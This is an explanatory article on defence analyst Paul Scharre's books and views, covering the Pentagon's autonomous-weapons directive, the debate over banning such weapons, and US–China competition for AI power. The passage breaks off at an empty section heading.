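# Paul Scharre on Autonomous Weapons and the Competition for AI Power

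## Paul Scharre, his two books and the terms they use

Paul Scharre is an American defence analyst who writes about autonomous weapons and about the competition between countries, above all the United States and China, for the power that artificial intelligence (AI) brings. He is executive vice president of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan and then worked at the US Department of Defense, where he led the group that drafted its policy on autonomy in weapons. His two books on these subjects are *Army of None* (2018), about how far weapons should be allowed to choose their own targets, and *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), about which countries stand to gain most from AI.

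### From reconnaissance to policy

According to his CNAS staff biography, *Paul Scharre*, he led a special operations reconnaissance team in the 3rd Ranger Battalion, part of the Army's elite light infantry, and completed several tours in the two wars. Reconnaissance teams spend much of their time watching people, and they have to work out who those people are and whether they pose a threat before anyone shoots. Scharre's first book is about whether a machine could take over that judgment.

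He next joined the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the mostly civilian staff that sets policy for the whole department. He worked on rules for unmanned and autonomous systems, surveillance programmes and directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and contributed to the department's 2010 and 2012 strategy documents. The most lasting result of his work there is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. When the Pentagon revised the policy in 2023, Scharre (2023) went through the new text almost paragraph by paragraph in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, noting what had changed. His notes are the most useful guide to the revision, though he was describing changes to a policy he had worked on himself.

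### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Pentagon classifies weapons by who selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of the Directive, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can "select and engage targets" (choose and attack them) with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The definition of an autonomous weapon has hardly changed since 2012, when the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) reported that it used "a human operator" where the current text has "an operator".

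A warship's rapid-fire gun for missile defence can fall into either category, depending on its mode. In manual mode, radar picks up an incoming missile, the computer tracks it, and a sailor approves the shot. The gun is then acting semi-autonomously, however much of the tracking and aiming the computer does, because the Pentagon allows software in this category to find targets, rank them and time the shot as long as a person selects the target. If more missiles appear than the crew can deal with one at a time, a sailor can switch the gun to automatic. The software then selects each missile and fires, which makes the same gun an autonomous weapon.

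Ships have had guns like this for decades. In *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, a March 2026 interview with Schneider, Michael Horowitz gave the example of the Phalanx, a naval gun with such an automatic mode. Horowitz is a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the Directive in 2023. By his count, about 40 militaries have fielded autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, often with simple rule-following software. The definition does not depend on machine learning, and a weapon that relies heavily on modern AI can still be semi-autonomous if a person chooses what it hits.

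The word "selected" is hard to interpret. A sailor can plainly select four missiles on a screen, but it is less clear whether a sailor can select every enemy missile that may come over the horizon in the next hour. The 2012 text left this open to argument. The 2023 text settles most of the question by requiring a specific target group to be a discrete set, such as a particular flight of aircraft or formation of tanks, rather than a general type of target. The gun therefore remains semi-autonomous if the sailor marks the four missiles, but is autonomous if told to shoot at anything that flies like a missile. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the revision.

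A weapon can count as semi-autonomous even if no one controls it after launch. Horowitz describes a pilot who fires a homing missile at what the pilot takes to be an enemy radar. Partway through the flight, the missile turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it unsupervised, even if the radar turns out to be on the roof of a school. Such "fire and forget" missiles count as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target beforehand. The Directive relies on the crew's tactics and training to make it likely that the seeker will find only that target when it turns on.

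People who argue about these weapons also use a second set of terms for the human's place in the "loop" of finding, choosing and attacking a target. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. The sailor who approves each shot is in the loop, and the sailor who has switched to automatic but stands ready to turn it off is on the loop. If the missiles come too fast for the sailor to catch a mistaken shot, the sailor is out of the loop, even though the console settings have not changed. The Pentagon's nearest equivalent to a human on the loop is an "operator-supervised" autonomous weapon, which operators must be able to halt before it does unacceptable damage.

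### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the Directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). (The Department of Defense has since adopted "Department of War" as a secondary name.) The Directive covers armed systems from design to use in the field. It leaves out cyber weapons, mines, unguided munitions and unarmed vehicles.

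The policy's central requirement is that designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" whenever they use force. American diplomats have built their position in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons around that phrase. The glossary does not define it, and the drafters left the officials who review each weapon to decide what is appropriate. The level of judgment that suits a gun shooting down missiles over open sea may be far too little for a drone over a town. The other requirements are more concrete. Developers must test the weapon realistically against adversaries who adapt and try to fool it. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or prompt the operator for further input. Its controls must show trained operators what it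 is doing and how to shut it off.

The Directive does not ban autonomous weapons, and it does not require a human in the loop. When the revision came out, Breaking Defense, a trade news site, reported Horowitz telling journalists that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Officials have sometimes been unclear about whether it requires a human in the loop. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 news report, a Pentagon official maintains that under the Directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". The phrase does not appear in the Directive, and the policy permits the ship's gun in automatic mode, which fires without anyone approving each shot. Horowitz told Schneider that the Directive governs how the Pentagon develops and fields weapons, and that human involvement in a given attack rests on the law of war and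 on separate guidance about the use of force.

The Directive requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons rather than banning them. Three officials must approve a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-ranking military officer. They must approve it again before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. Among other things, they check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have examined it.

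Purely semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Another exemption, relevant to the ship, covers operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles or bases against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one by one. These weapons may fire on "materiel", meaning equipment such as missiles and aircraft, but never on people. Since 2023 a similar exemption has covered the defence of uncrewed vessels and vehicles.

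| The ship's missile defence | Human role | Category | Senior review under the 2023 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual mode only; a sailor approves each target | In the loop | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Has an automatic mode; a sailor aboard can stop it | On the loop | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |
| Same automatic mode on an uncrewed ship, with a remote operator who can stop it | On the loop | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No (the 2012 text required it) |
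| Automatic mode that nobody can stop in time | Out of the loop | Autonomous | Yes |

Even where the review applies, the deputy secretary of defense can waive it in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders can't easily tell how much effect the review has in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) points out that in 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through it, and in January 2023 a Pentagon official declined to say whether any had. That record is equally consistent with the military avoiding the weapons in question and with program managers finding ways not to trigger the review.

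### The 2023 revision and the 2026 order to update

The revision lengthened the Directive from 15 pages to 24. Breaking Defense found no major new limits in the added pages, and Horowitz himself called the revision "not a major policy change". Much of the new material is guidance for officials on applying the old policy. A flowchart shows which weapons need review, a working group advises program offices that are unsure, and the acquisition system now has a step that Scharre likens to a box to check, so that a weapon does not get through unexamined. The Directive also incorporates the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. According to an official cited in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), AI was likely to play a growing part in weapons, though some autonomous systems would not use it.

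Some of the substantive changes are stricter. The 2012 text limited the time in which an autonomous weapon could carry out attacks, and the new one also limits the area. Scharre reads this as ruling out weapons that roam without bounds. A weapon that has passed review must go through it again if its software, mission, surroundings or targets change substantially. The Pentagon must also monitor weapons in service for such changes. Scharre links this to brittleness, the tendency of automated systems to fail badly outside the conditions their builders planned for.

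Other changes loosen the policy. Tests once had to "ensure" that a weapon works as intended and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that it does. Any one of the senior officials can now request a waiver, whereas the old wording required them to ask together. The Navy may also put a supervised automatic gun on an uncrewed ship without special approval. Scharre noticed that a gun on a crewed ship is exempt only when it defends against sudden or massed attacks, but that the drafters oddly left this condition out for uncrewed ships. As written, the policy gives the gun more latitude when there is no crew aboard to shut it off. Human Rights Watch considered the whole revision an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons.

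Another revision is overdue. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the Directive and told it to review the policy every year after that. The memorandum also calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for AI that is reliable and controllable. A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that he worried a hurried rewrite would cut testing and human judgment and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want weapons that work, but he would like Congress to write the human role into law. The memorandum also revived an argument about definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* urges the Pentagon to count targeting software as a weapon,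 while Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favors a lighter update.

The 90 days ran out in early September. As of early December 2026, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text still seems to be in force. The Pentagon has moved faster on its plans for the weapons themselves. On 2 December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials want a new four-star command for drones and robotic systems to begin operating by October 2027.

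### The two books

In *Army of None*, Scharre (2018) asks how much of the decision to kill should be handed to machines, a question that the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" leaves open. He follows autonomy in weapons from the German noise-seeking torpedoes of the Second World War to robot ships that hunt submarines. He also describes failures, such as the computer breakdown on F-22 fighters the first time they crossed the International Date Line. He argues that militaries should use the technology where it makes war more precise and humane, often by combining human and machine judgment, but should not give up human judgment over life and death. He also questions whether a ban that democracies obeyed would restrain the regimes they fear most. The book won the 2019 Colby Award, an American prize for writing on military and intelligence affairs, and Bill Gates put it among his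 five best books of 2018.

In *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre (2023) turns from individual weapons to competition between countries. He argues that data, computing power, talent and institutions will decide who leads in AI. Data is plentiful but needs collecting and refining. Computing power comes from advanced chips, and whoever controls their supply has leverage over rivals. Talent goes where researchers and companies want to be. Institutions, perhaps the most important of the four, are the organisations that turn the technology into economic and military strength. Scharre contrasts China's close alliance of state, companies and surveillance with the friction between the Pentagon and American technology firms, and concludes that this friction makes democracies more resilient. *TIME* named him one of the 100 most influential people in AI in 2023.

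A growing number of governments and campaign groups want a treaty to regulate or ban autonomous weapons, but Scharre doubts that a general ban would hold. Much depends on which weapons the treaty would cover. A ban on everything that fits the Pentagon's definition would include supervised defensive weapons like the ship's gun, which at least thirty countries already had by Scharre's 2018 count.

The argument about national strength depends on which of the four factors matters most. If it is computing power, then export controls, the government limits on selling advanced chips abroad, could largely decide the contest. But a country with better chips could still lose to a rival that puts weaker AI to better use if institutions matter most.

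Together, the two books raise the harder problem of whether two rivals can keep competing without losing control of what their weapons do. A dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic brought this problem into public view in early 2026. Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT, wrote in his endorsement of *Four Battlegrounds* that the United States and China, in arming themselves with AI so as not to cede control to each other, may cede too much of it to machines. A captain with too many missiles on the screen has good reason to switch to automatic, and so does the captain on the other side.

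## Should weapons be allowed to choose their own targets?

In *Army of None*, Scharre accepts that some weapons can lawfully and usefully choose their own targets, especially when they fire at equipment and no person could react in time. He does not object, for example, to a captain switching a ship's gun to automatic. He wants people to keep the decisions that depend on context and moral stakes.

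Scharre told an audience at the Carnegie Council in May 2018 that the law of war does not require humans to make targeting decisions. It restricts the results of an attack. Armies may not aim at civilians, and incidental civilian deaths may not be out of proportion to the military gain. An autonomous weapon would struggle to meet that standard in a crowded city but could meet it under the sea.

Scharre's example of a fully autonomous weapon already in service is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that can search hundreds of kilometres for up to two and a half hours and attack any enemy radar it finds. Its crew can launch it because they think there are probably radars in the area, whereas a pilot who fires an ordinary radar-homing missile has already picked up a radar's signal. Scharre compares the missile to a police dog sent after a fleeing suspect, and a wide-ranging weapon like the Harpy to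 a stray dog that attacks whomever it likes. Even so, he finds it hard to see the Harpy as inherently immoral.

Overall, Scharre expects fully autonomous weapons to bring faster fighting, worse accidents and less human control. But he names cases where full autonomy might be the more humane choice, such as rescuing hostages where communications have failed. Some readers have taken him to be stricter than this. In his review of Scharre in *Arms Control Today*, Michael Klare concludes that the risk of misjudgment rules out using such weapons without human supervision.

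### The girl with the goats

In the spring of 2004 Scharre's sniper team was watching infiltration routes from a mountain on the Afghan-Pakistani border when a farmer spotted them. A girl of five or six came up from the village with two goats and walked a long, slow loop around the team, glancing at them. The soldiers heard chirping and thought she was whistling to the goats. They later realised it was a radio and she had been reporting their position. Taliban fighters arrived soon after she left. The team fought them off and called for extraction as a crowd of villagers gathered below.

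Under the law of war, behaviour makes someone a combatant regardless of age, so in Scharre's account it would have been legal to kill the girl. When the soldiers later discussed what they should have done differently, nobody suggested killing her. They all knew it would have been wrong. Scharre argues that a robot programmed to kill lawful combatants would have attacked her. *Book review*, by the British campaign group Drone Wars, also opens with this story.

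A programmer could add a rule against shooting children. That rule would have protected this girl, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand, and the next hard case might not involve a child. Sean Welsh, a philosopher who works on machine ethics, had only one complaint in his review of Scharre's book, which was that it is a little dismissive of AI's ability to make moral decisions. The girl's story shows that a machine that follows only the law may do something terrible. It doesn't refute Welsh, because a better machine might be able to do more than follow the law.

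The soldiers also had to judge, earlier, that a child herding goats was a scout. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Scharre distinguished that kind of judgment from simple recognition. A drone's camera might show someone holding an object in a dark alley. Engineers can collect thousands of images of rifles and rakes in different light and from different angles, and AI will probably become better than people at telling them apart. Judging whether the person holding the rifle is an enemy is much harder. Civilians in the area may carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits, and a man with a shovel may have just buried a bomb. Scharre would use AI where there is good data and a clear measure of success, and leave decisions to people where the right answer depends on context.

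He conceded in the same interview that systems able to reason might one day combine such information, though he would be very cautious about relying on them. This part of his case could weaken as AI improves. His other reason, that people understand the moral stakes of killing, does not depend on the machine's accuracy.

### What went wrong with the Patriot

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the US Army's Patriot batteries, which fire guided missiles at enemy aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly aircraft. In March a Patriot shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. In early April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

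The Patriot's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that homes in on radars like the battery's own. The electronic signal that should have identified the plane as friendly did not work. Before the second shootdown, electromagnetic interference had produced tracks of ballistic missiles that did not exist. The operators thought they were shooting at missiles, but the system was targeting aircraft.

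Scharre uses the shootdowns to illustrate brittleness, which means that a system may work very well until it encounters something its builders did not plan for. He gives a harmless example from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. IBM's Watson, which beat two human champions in 2011, repeated a wrong answer that one of them had just given. Its programmers had not equipped it to account for other contestants' mistakes because they thought the situation was too unlikely to matter. Users can manage brittleness if they know a system's limits, but the Patriot crews either did not know the system's weak points or did not allow for them enough.

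The crews also suffered from automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output more than it deserves. Although they were in the loop, they did not question the computer's output. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and it recommended giving operators more oversight and control. These deaths are evidence against treating human approval as a sufficient safeguard. Scharre argues that a person can act as a fail-safe only by judging independently, with enough time and information to do so.

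More testing would help, but it can't cover every combination of weather, human error and enemy trickery. A semi-autonomous weapon that makes a mistake waits for a person before it attacks again, while a fully autonomous one may repeat the mistake until it runs out of ammunition or targets. Scharre doesn't claim that fully autonomous weapons fail more often than others.

### Which bans last, and four places to draw a line

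Scharre thinks the success of past weapons bans depended on how horrible the weapon seemed, how useful it was, and how many states had to cooperate. Governments readily banned lasers designed to blind people, which were repellent and of limited use. Attempts between the world wars to ban submarines and bombers failed because both were too useful. In his view, states hold back because they fear retaliation in kind, and a treaty helps by setting a clear line. States also need to see whether others are keeping to it. This is difficult with autonomous weapons because the forbidden part is software. If a robot destroys a tank, an outsider can't tell whether a person approved the shot.

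He first considers the complete ban that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of activist groups, has called for. He thinks its drafters could exempt defensive weapons like the ship's gun, which stay fixed in place or on crewed vehicles. He would also exempt expendable munitions such as the Harpy, since armies want some sign of an enemy before they use one up. The ban would then cover only robotic vehicles that patrol and attack by themselves. He argues that even this narrower ban would probably collapse in wartime, because a software patch could let an armed robot attack without human approval.

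His second option is to ban only autonomous weapons that target people. The line is clearer, and these weapons are more horrifying. Soldiers can climb out of a tank that a machine has targeted, but they have no similar way to escape a weapon that targets people. Scharre also thought in 2018 that armies had less need of such weapons. *Targeting people* (2019), a briefing from the British disarmament group Article 36, argues for such a ban.

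The third option, "rules of the road", would be a non-binding code to stop robots from starting or widening a fight by accident, for example by having them hold fire unless fired on first. Scharre said in an interview for Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons* that the key question was whether the United States, Russia and China had any room to agree on such rules. The fourth is a general principle that people must exercise judgment over the use of lethal force, whatever machines become able to do.

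Scharre withholds his own opinion until the conclusion, as an Air Force review points out, and there he asks states to work out together which uses of autonomy go too far. His position is closest to the fourth option. The reason, given in CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018), is that any rule based on today's technology will soon be out of date. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) argues, however, that although a ban on all military AI is probably infeasible, limits may work in specific cases.

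### The case for a ban

Campaigners think an undefined principle won't restrain anyone. Human Rights Watch warns in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that these weapons would struggle to tell civilians from fighters because they miss subtle signs of what people intend, and that biased algorithms could disproportionately harm women, people of colour and people with disabilities. Scharre largely shares the concern about telling civilians from fighters, but he and the campaigners disagree about whether a treaty would reduce the problem.

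They also differ over responsibility. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argued in a 2007 paper that when an autonomous weapon commits what would be a war crime, it may be unfair to blame the programmer or the commander, who could not have predicted the act, and pointless to blame the machine. Scharre answers in Stanford News' *In Drell Lecture, speaker calls for ethics and humanity* that a weapon is no more a legal agent than a rifle, so the people who use it remain bound by the law. That establishes who has the duty, but not how a court should treat a commander who took reasonable care and still could not foresee the killing, which is the case that troubles Sparrow.

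Scharre's main objection to a ban is still that it would disarm only the states that obey it. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch told him that a treaty would still create a stigma, which affects even countries that never sign. Scharre agrees that stigma can restrain governments, but notes that dictators have kept using chemical weapons despite it. He was also suspicious of the 22 countries then backing a ban, including Cuba, Pakistan and Zimbabwe. None was a major military power, and he thought most wanted to constrain stronger states.

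That last argument has become less convincing. Welsh noted in a review of Scharre's book that China had declared support for some kind of ban just after the book went to press, although it defined the weapons unusually. Welsh also noted that campaign groups had led the way to the treaty banning landmines without the great powers. The seven countries that proposed treaty negotiations in November 2026 were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama, which are hard to describe as a group of regimes indifferent to human rights. Carvin (2018) made a different criticism in *War Machines*, that Scharre says little about American allies who may be unable to keep up with autonomous weapons or make their own systems work with them.

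The sharpest public exchange was over *Slaughterbots*, a film released in November 2017 by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from AI. In the film, swarms of tiny drones with explosive charges hunt down students and politicians. Scharre replied in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that he doubted the plot's assumptions that governments would mass-produce the drones, fail to keep them from terrorists and find no defence against them. In January 2018 Russell and three colleagues answered that a few people could launch such weapons in enormous numbers, and that a ban would stop arms companies from manufacturing them on that scale. Scharre had reason to distrust a frightening film as a guide to policy, but Carvin criticised his own book for referring to films on nearly every page, which she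 thought could distort the subject.

### The case for more autonomy

Others think Scharre asks for too much human control. Machines don't get angry, tired or vengeful, and the roboticist Ron Arkin argues that they need only be morally better than the average soldier, not perfect, to be worth using. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* supports him with a 2006 Army Surgeon General's office study of American troops in Iraq. Soldiers admitted to war crimes, failed to report others they had seen, and often did not know what counted as a war crime.

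The study is good evidence of how badly people can behave in war, but it has no comparable record of how autonomous weapons perform among civilians. Scharre replies that Arkin's side confuses the benefits of automation with the benefits of removing the person, since an army could have a machine check the target and a person make the decision.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a Ranger platoon in a 27-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all appeared to locate the enemy, and he authorised his men to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI that compared the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but he still opposes letting it decide. He argues that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but that close combat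 on the ground depends on reading people's intentions. His account supports Scharre's combination of person and machine, but it also shows that a skilled, conscientious person with good information can make the wrong decision.

### Can anyone define "autonomous" well enough to regulate it?

Scharre has complained about the vocabulary for more than a decade. In CNAS's *Before Anyone Bans Killer Robots, We Have to Define What They Are* (2015), he said campaigners wanted to ban something that nobody could identify. Goose told him that starting with a definition was unwise because governments would immediately ask for exceptions. Scharre answered that leaving the definition until later had worked for landmines only because everyone already knew what a landmine was.

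Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of the Directive, and the Georgetown analyst Lauren Kahn made a similar complaint in October 2026. They write in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that people use one term for anything from a cruise missile that flies without GPS to a machine that decides whom to kill. They argue that autonomy is a matter of degree and depends on how people use a weapon as well as on its technology. They would ask how autonomous a weapon is, and would exclude software that recommends targets to commanders from the category.

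Even the Pentagon's fairly precise test gives uncertain answers in the field. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a drone swarm after a tank formation detected by aerial reconnaissance 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. A person selected the formation, but it is unclear whether the drones may hunt for each tank separately. The article also describes the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can carry out a whole mission by themselves. According to the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision to attack, so the rules for using the drone make it semi-autonomous.

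Ukraine provides harder cases. Both sides jam radio links, so drone makers have added terminal guidance, which lets a drone follow its target over the last stretch even if the signal drops. The Pentagon's definition counts this as semi-autonomous because a pilot picks the target on a screen. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an attack about two years earlier by ten drones that few would dispute were autonomous. People chose the area, a field near Bakhmut, and AI identified the targets in it. The drones killed at least two combatants.

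A Russian drone attack that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 falls in between. Press reports called the drone fully autonomous, but Sparrow, who supports a ban, was not convinced. In Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he says the drone was built to recognise propane tanks and that someone had launched it towards a chosen filling station. The Pentagon would probably call the weapon semi-autonomous if the operator meant to hit the tanks at that station, but it was autonomous if the operator meant it to hit any propane tanks it came across. Because the classification depends on what the operator intended, an investigator might be unable to settle it even with the complete wreckage and all the software.

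The war has also weakened the case for Scharre's second option, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. In 2018 he thought armies had little need for such weapons, because the usual reasons for autonomy, speed and lost communications, seldom applied. Sparrow points out that Ukrainian drones can now chase a particular person even when jamming cuts their communications. The ban would also have allowed the drone in Zaporizhzhia, which was aimed at gas tanks.

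Diplomats did agree on a description, which a UN group of experts adopted on 4 September 2026. It covers weapons and linked technology capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari warns that the word "capable" could make the description cover a sensor merely because it might feed information to such a weapon. Read literally, the description might also cover the ship's gun, which can fire on a crewed aircraft in automatic mode.

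So a single line between autonomous and other weapons is unlikely to work. Governments can instead limit how long a weapon searches, how large an area it covers, what it may attack and whether civilians may be nearby. The Directive already sets some of these limits. They are as hard to verify as a ban, but they would apply to the drone in Zaporizhzhia whether or not it was classed as autonomous.

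The greater obstacle is political, because the UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Scharre wrote in 2018 that a full ban was almost certain to fail there, and he has been right so far. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, a majority backed negotiations on a binding agreement by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened overnight, with "protocol" changed to "instrument", "negotiate" changed to "elaborate", and a reference to prohibitions removed. Løvold works for a group that wants a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that the conference ended with two more years of discussion and no commitment to binding rules. Some campaigners now want to pursue the treaty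 outside the convention, as others did with landmines. Russia and the United States could not veto it there, but they would not have to join.

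## Data, computing power, talent and institutions as sources of national power

*Four Battlegrounds* is about how a country gets ahead in AI. In 2023 Scharre thought the United States was in the stronger position but could lose it. China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, published more AI papers than the United States and was on course to spend billions on large projects. By June 2026 he had revised much of this assessment. He now thinks the two countries' AI models are roughly equal, and that the contest depends on how many chips each country has to run its models and how well its armed forces use those models.

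### What Scharre thought in 2023

Scharre compares data to coal and oil because it needs refining. The US military films vast areas from the air, for instance, and in Project Maven the Pentagon developed AI to find things in the video that analysts could act on. John Nash, who reviewed the book for the Australian Army, also highlights the Air Force's use of AI to predict aircraft faults before they grounded a plane, which could eventually save the Pentagon billions of dollars.

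Scharre argues that neither China nor the United States has a decisive lead in data, although people often assume that China's larger population and supposedly weaker privacy laws give it the advantage. *Reimagining Democracy's Defense* (Siddarth, 2023), a review for the *Journal of Democracy*, explains that he considers quality more important than quantity. He also argues that although the Chinese state may collect more data about its citizens, it restricts collection by companies more tightly than the United States does. On this account, much of what would improve access to data is administrative. Scharre has since praised a January 2026 Pentagon strategy that requires officials who deny a request for data to justify the refusal within seven days.

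Very few companies can make the advanced chips that provide computing power. TSMC in Taiwan dominates the manufacturing of chips for other firms. ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuits. American companies dominate chip-design software and have a large share of the market for manufacturing equipment, so Scharre judged the United States far better placed than China. A government that controls one of these steps can refuse a rival the chips, or the tools for making its own. Scharre proposed subsidies for American factories, tighter security around key components, and export controls coordinated with allies, whose firms could otherwise sell what American firms may not. The aim was to keep China dependent on foreign chips.

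Scharre thought the United States led in AI talent but was undermining its lead. Its universities and technology companies attract researchers from around the world, but its immigration rules keep many out. He wanted easier immigration for people with advanced degrees, which the National Security Commission on AI, a panel set up by Congress, had called a "national security imperative". He also proposed more money for universities, according to *Publishers Weekly*, and a crackdown on Chinese espionage, recruitment and theft of intellectual property. The crackdown could undermine efforts to attract talent if it treats Chinese researchers as suspects and drives them away.

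Scharre found many faults in American institutions. Start-ups struggle with the Pentagon's complicated procurement process, and Google gave up its work on Project Maven in 2018 after employees objected. A reviewer on LessWrong, an online forum where many members worry about advanced AI, thought the most telling example was JEDI, a cloud computing contract that the Pentagon proposed in 2017. Amazon's supporters and opponents could each block an award that went against them, and the Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021. Scharre mainly proposed making it quicker and simpler for start-ups to work with the military.

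### What the reviewers objected to

The LessWrong reviewer thought "battlegrounds" an odd name for the four factors and preferred "resources". That seems right for data, since one air force's maintenance records don't reduce another's. Chips and researchers are more like battlegrounds, because one country can withhold chips from another and hire away its researchers. Institutions don't fit either word very well, because nobody can capture or stockpile a good procurement system.

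The same LessWrong reviewer complained that Scharre never seemed willing to imagine AI doing jobs it could not already do. Scharre had written that readers needn't fear "robots rising up", at least not soon, because the danger for now came from people using AI maliciously or carelessly. Nash admired this restraint and thought most detailed predictions of future war were no better than guesses. Robert Bunker, who reviewed the book for the US Army War College, called it "fascinating and important". The LessWrong reviewer has turned out to be more accurate about the pace of change. Three years after the book came out, the US military was using AI to prioritise targets in a war with Iran. This was probably the first significant battlefield use of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

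The reviewer also accused Scharre of steering readers towards war with China, because about a quarter of the book describes Chinese repression. This accusation is hard to reconcile with his recommendations, which are mostly chip controls, visas and faster procurement.

Siddarth, who directs the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, agreed that the United States was well placed to win in all four areas. But she criticized Scharre for calling on democracies to "advance a positive agenda for AI governance" without supplying one. He discussed bias in AI and technical standards shared with allies, but not what to do about a few companies controlling the best models or workers losing out to AI, or how the public might have a say. She suggested an international body to track AI's effects on society, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Her criticism concerns what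 democracies should do with AI and largely doesn't challenge Scharre's account of where the power comes from.

### Cheap drones and expensive missiles

Scharre set out his new view in *Losing the War of the Future*, a June 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay written after a 39-day war with Iran that spring. The United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes, but Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones, killed seven US service members and destroyed a $300 million early-warning aircraft. Scharre concludes that the United States no longer has a discernible lead in drones or AI, the technologies now changing warfare, and will not be able to gain one.

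The price of air defence is part of the problem. By Scharre's figures, a Patriot missile costs $4 million and one of Iran's Shahed drones about $35,000, so the defender spends about 114 times as much as the attacker. A newer interceptor, the Merops, costs around $15,000, less than half as much as the drone. But Scharre mentions that some recent estimates put the Shahed at only $7,000, in which case even the Merops costs about twice as much as its target.

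| Interceptor | Price | Cost relative to a $35,000 drone | Cost relative to a $7,000 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $4 million | 114 times | 571 times |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 times | 18 times |
| Merops | $15,000 | 0.4 times | 2.1 times |

The ratios hold only if one interceptor is enough for each drone, and they leave out the value of the drone's target. Spending $4 million to save a $300 million aircraft is worthwhile as long as the supply of missiles lasts. The United States used roughly half of its Patriot missiles in the war, and Scharre expects replacing them to take years.

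The United States also struggles to make cheap drones. Ukraine produces four million a year, while the US Army was acquiring 50,000. Replicator, a Pentagon programme that began in 2023, aimed to field thousands of autonomous systems quickly but yielded hundreds. Small military drones grew out of the hobby market, which the Chinese company DJI dominates. As a result, the Pentagon pays far more for American models, and even these often contain Chinese parts. The Pentagon now plans to spend over $1 billion on 340,000 drones by 2027, or about $3,000 each. The Army wants at least a million by 2028.

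### The same models, but not the same number of chips

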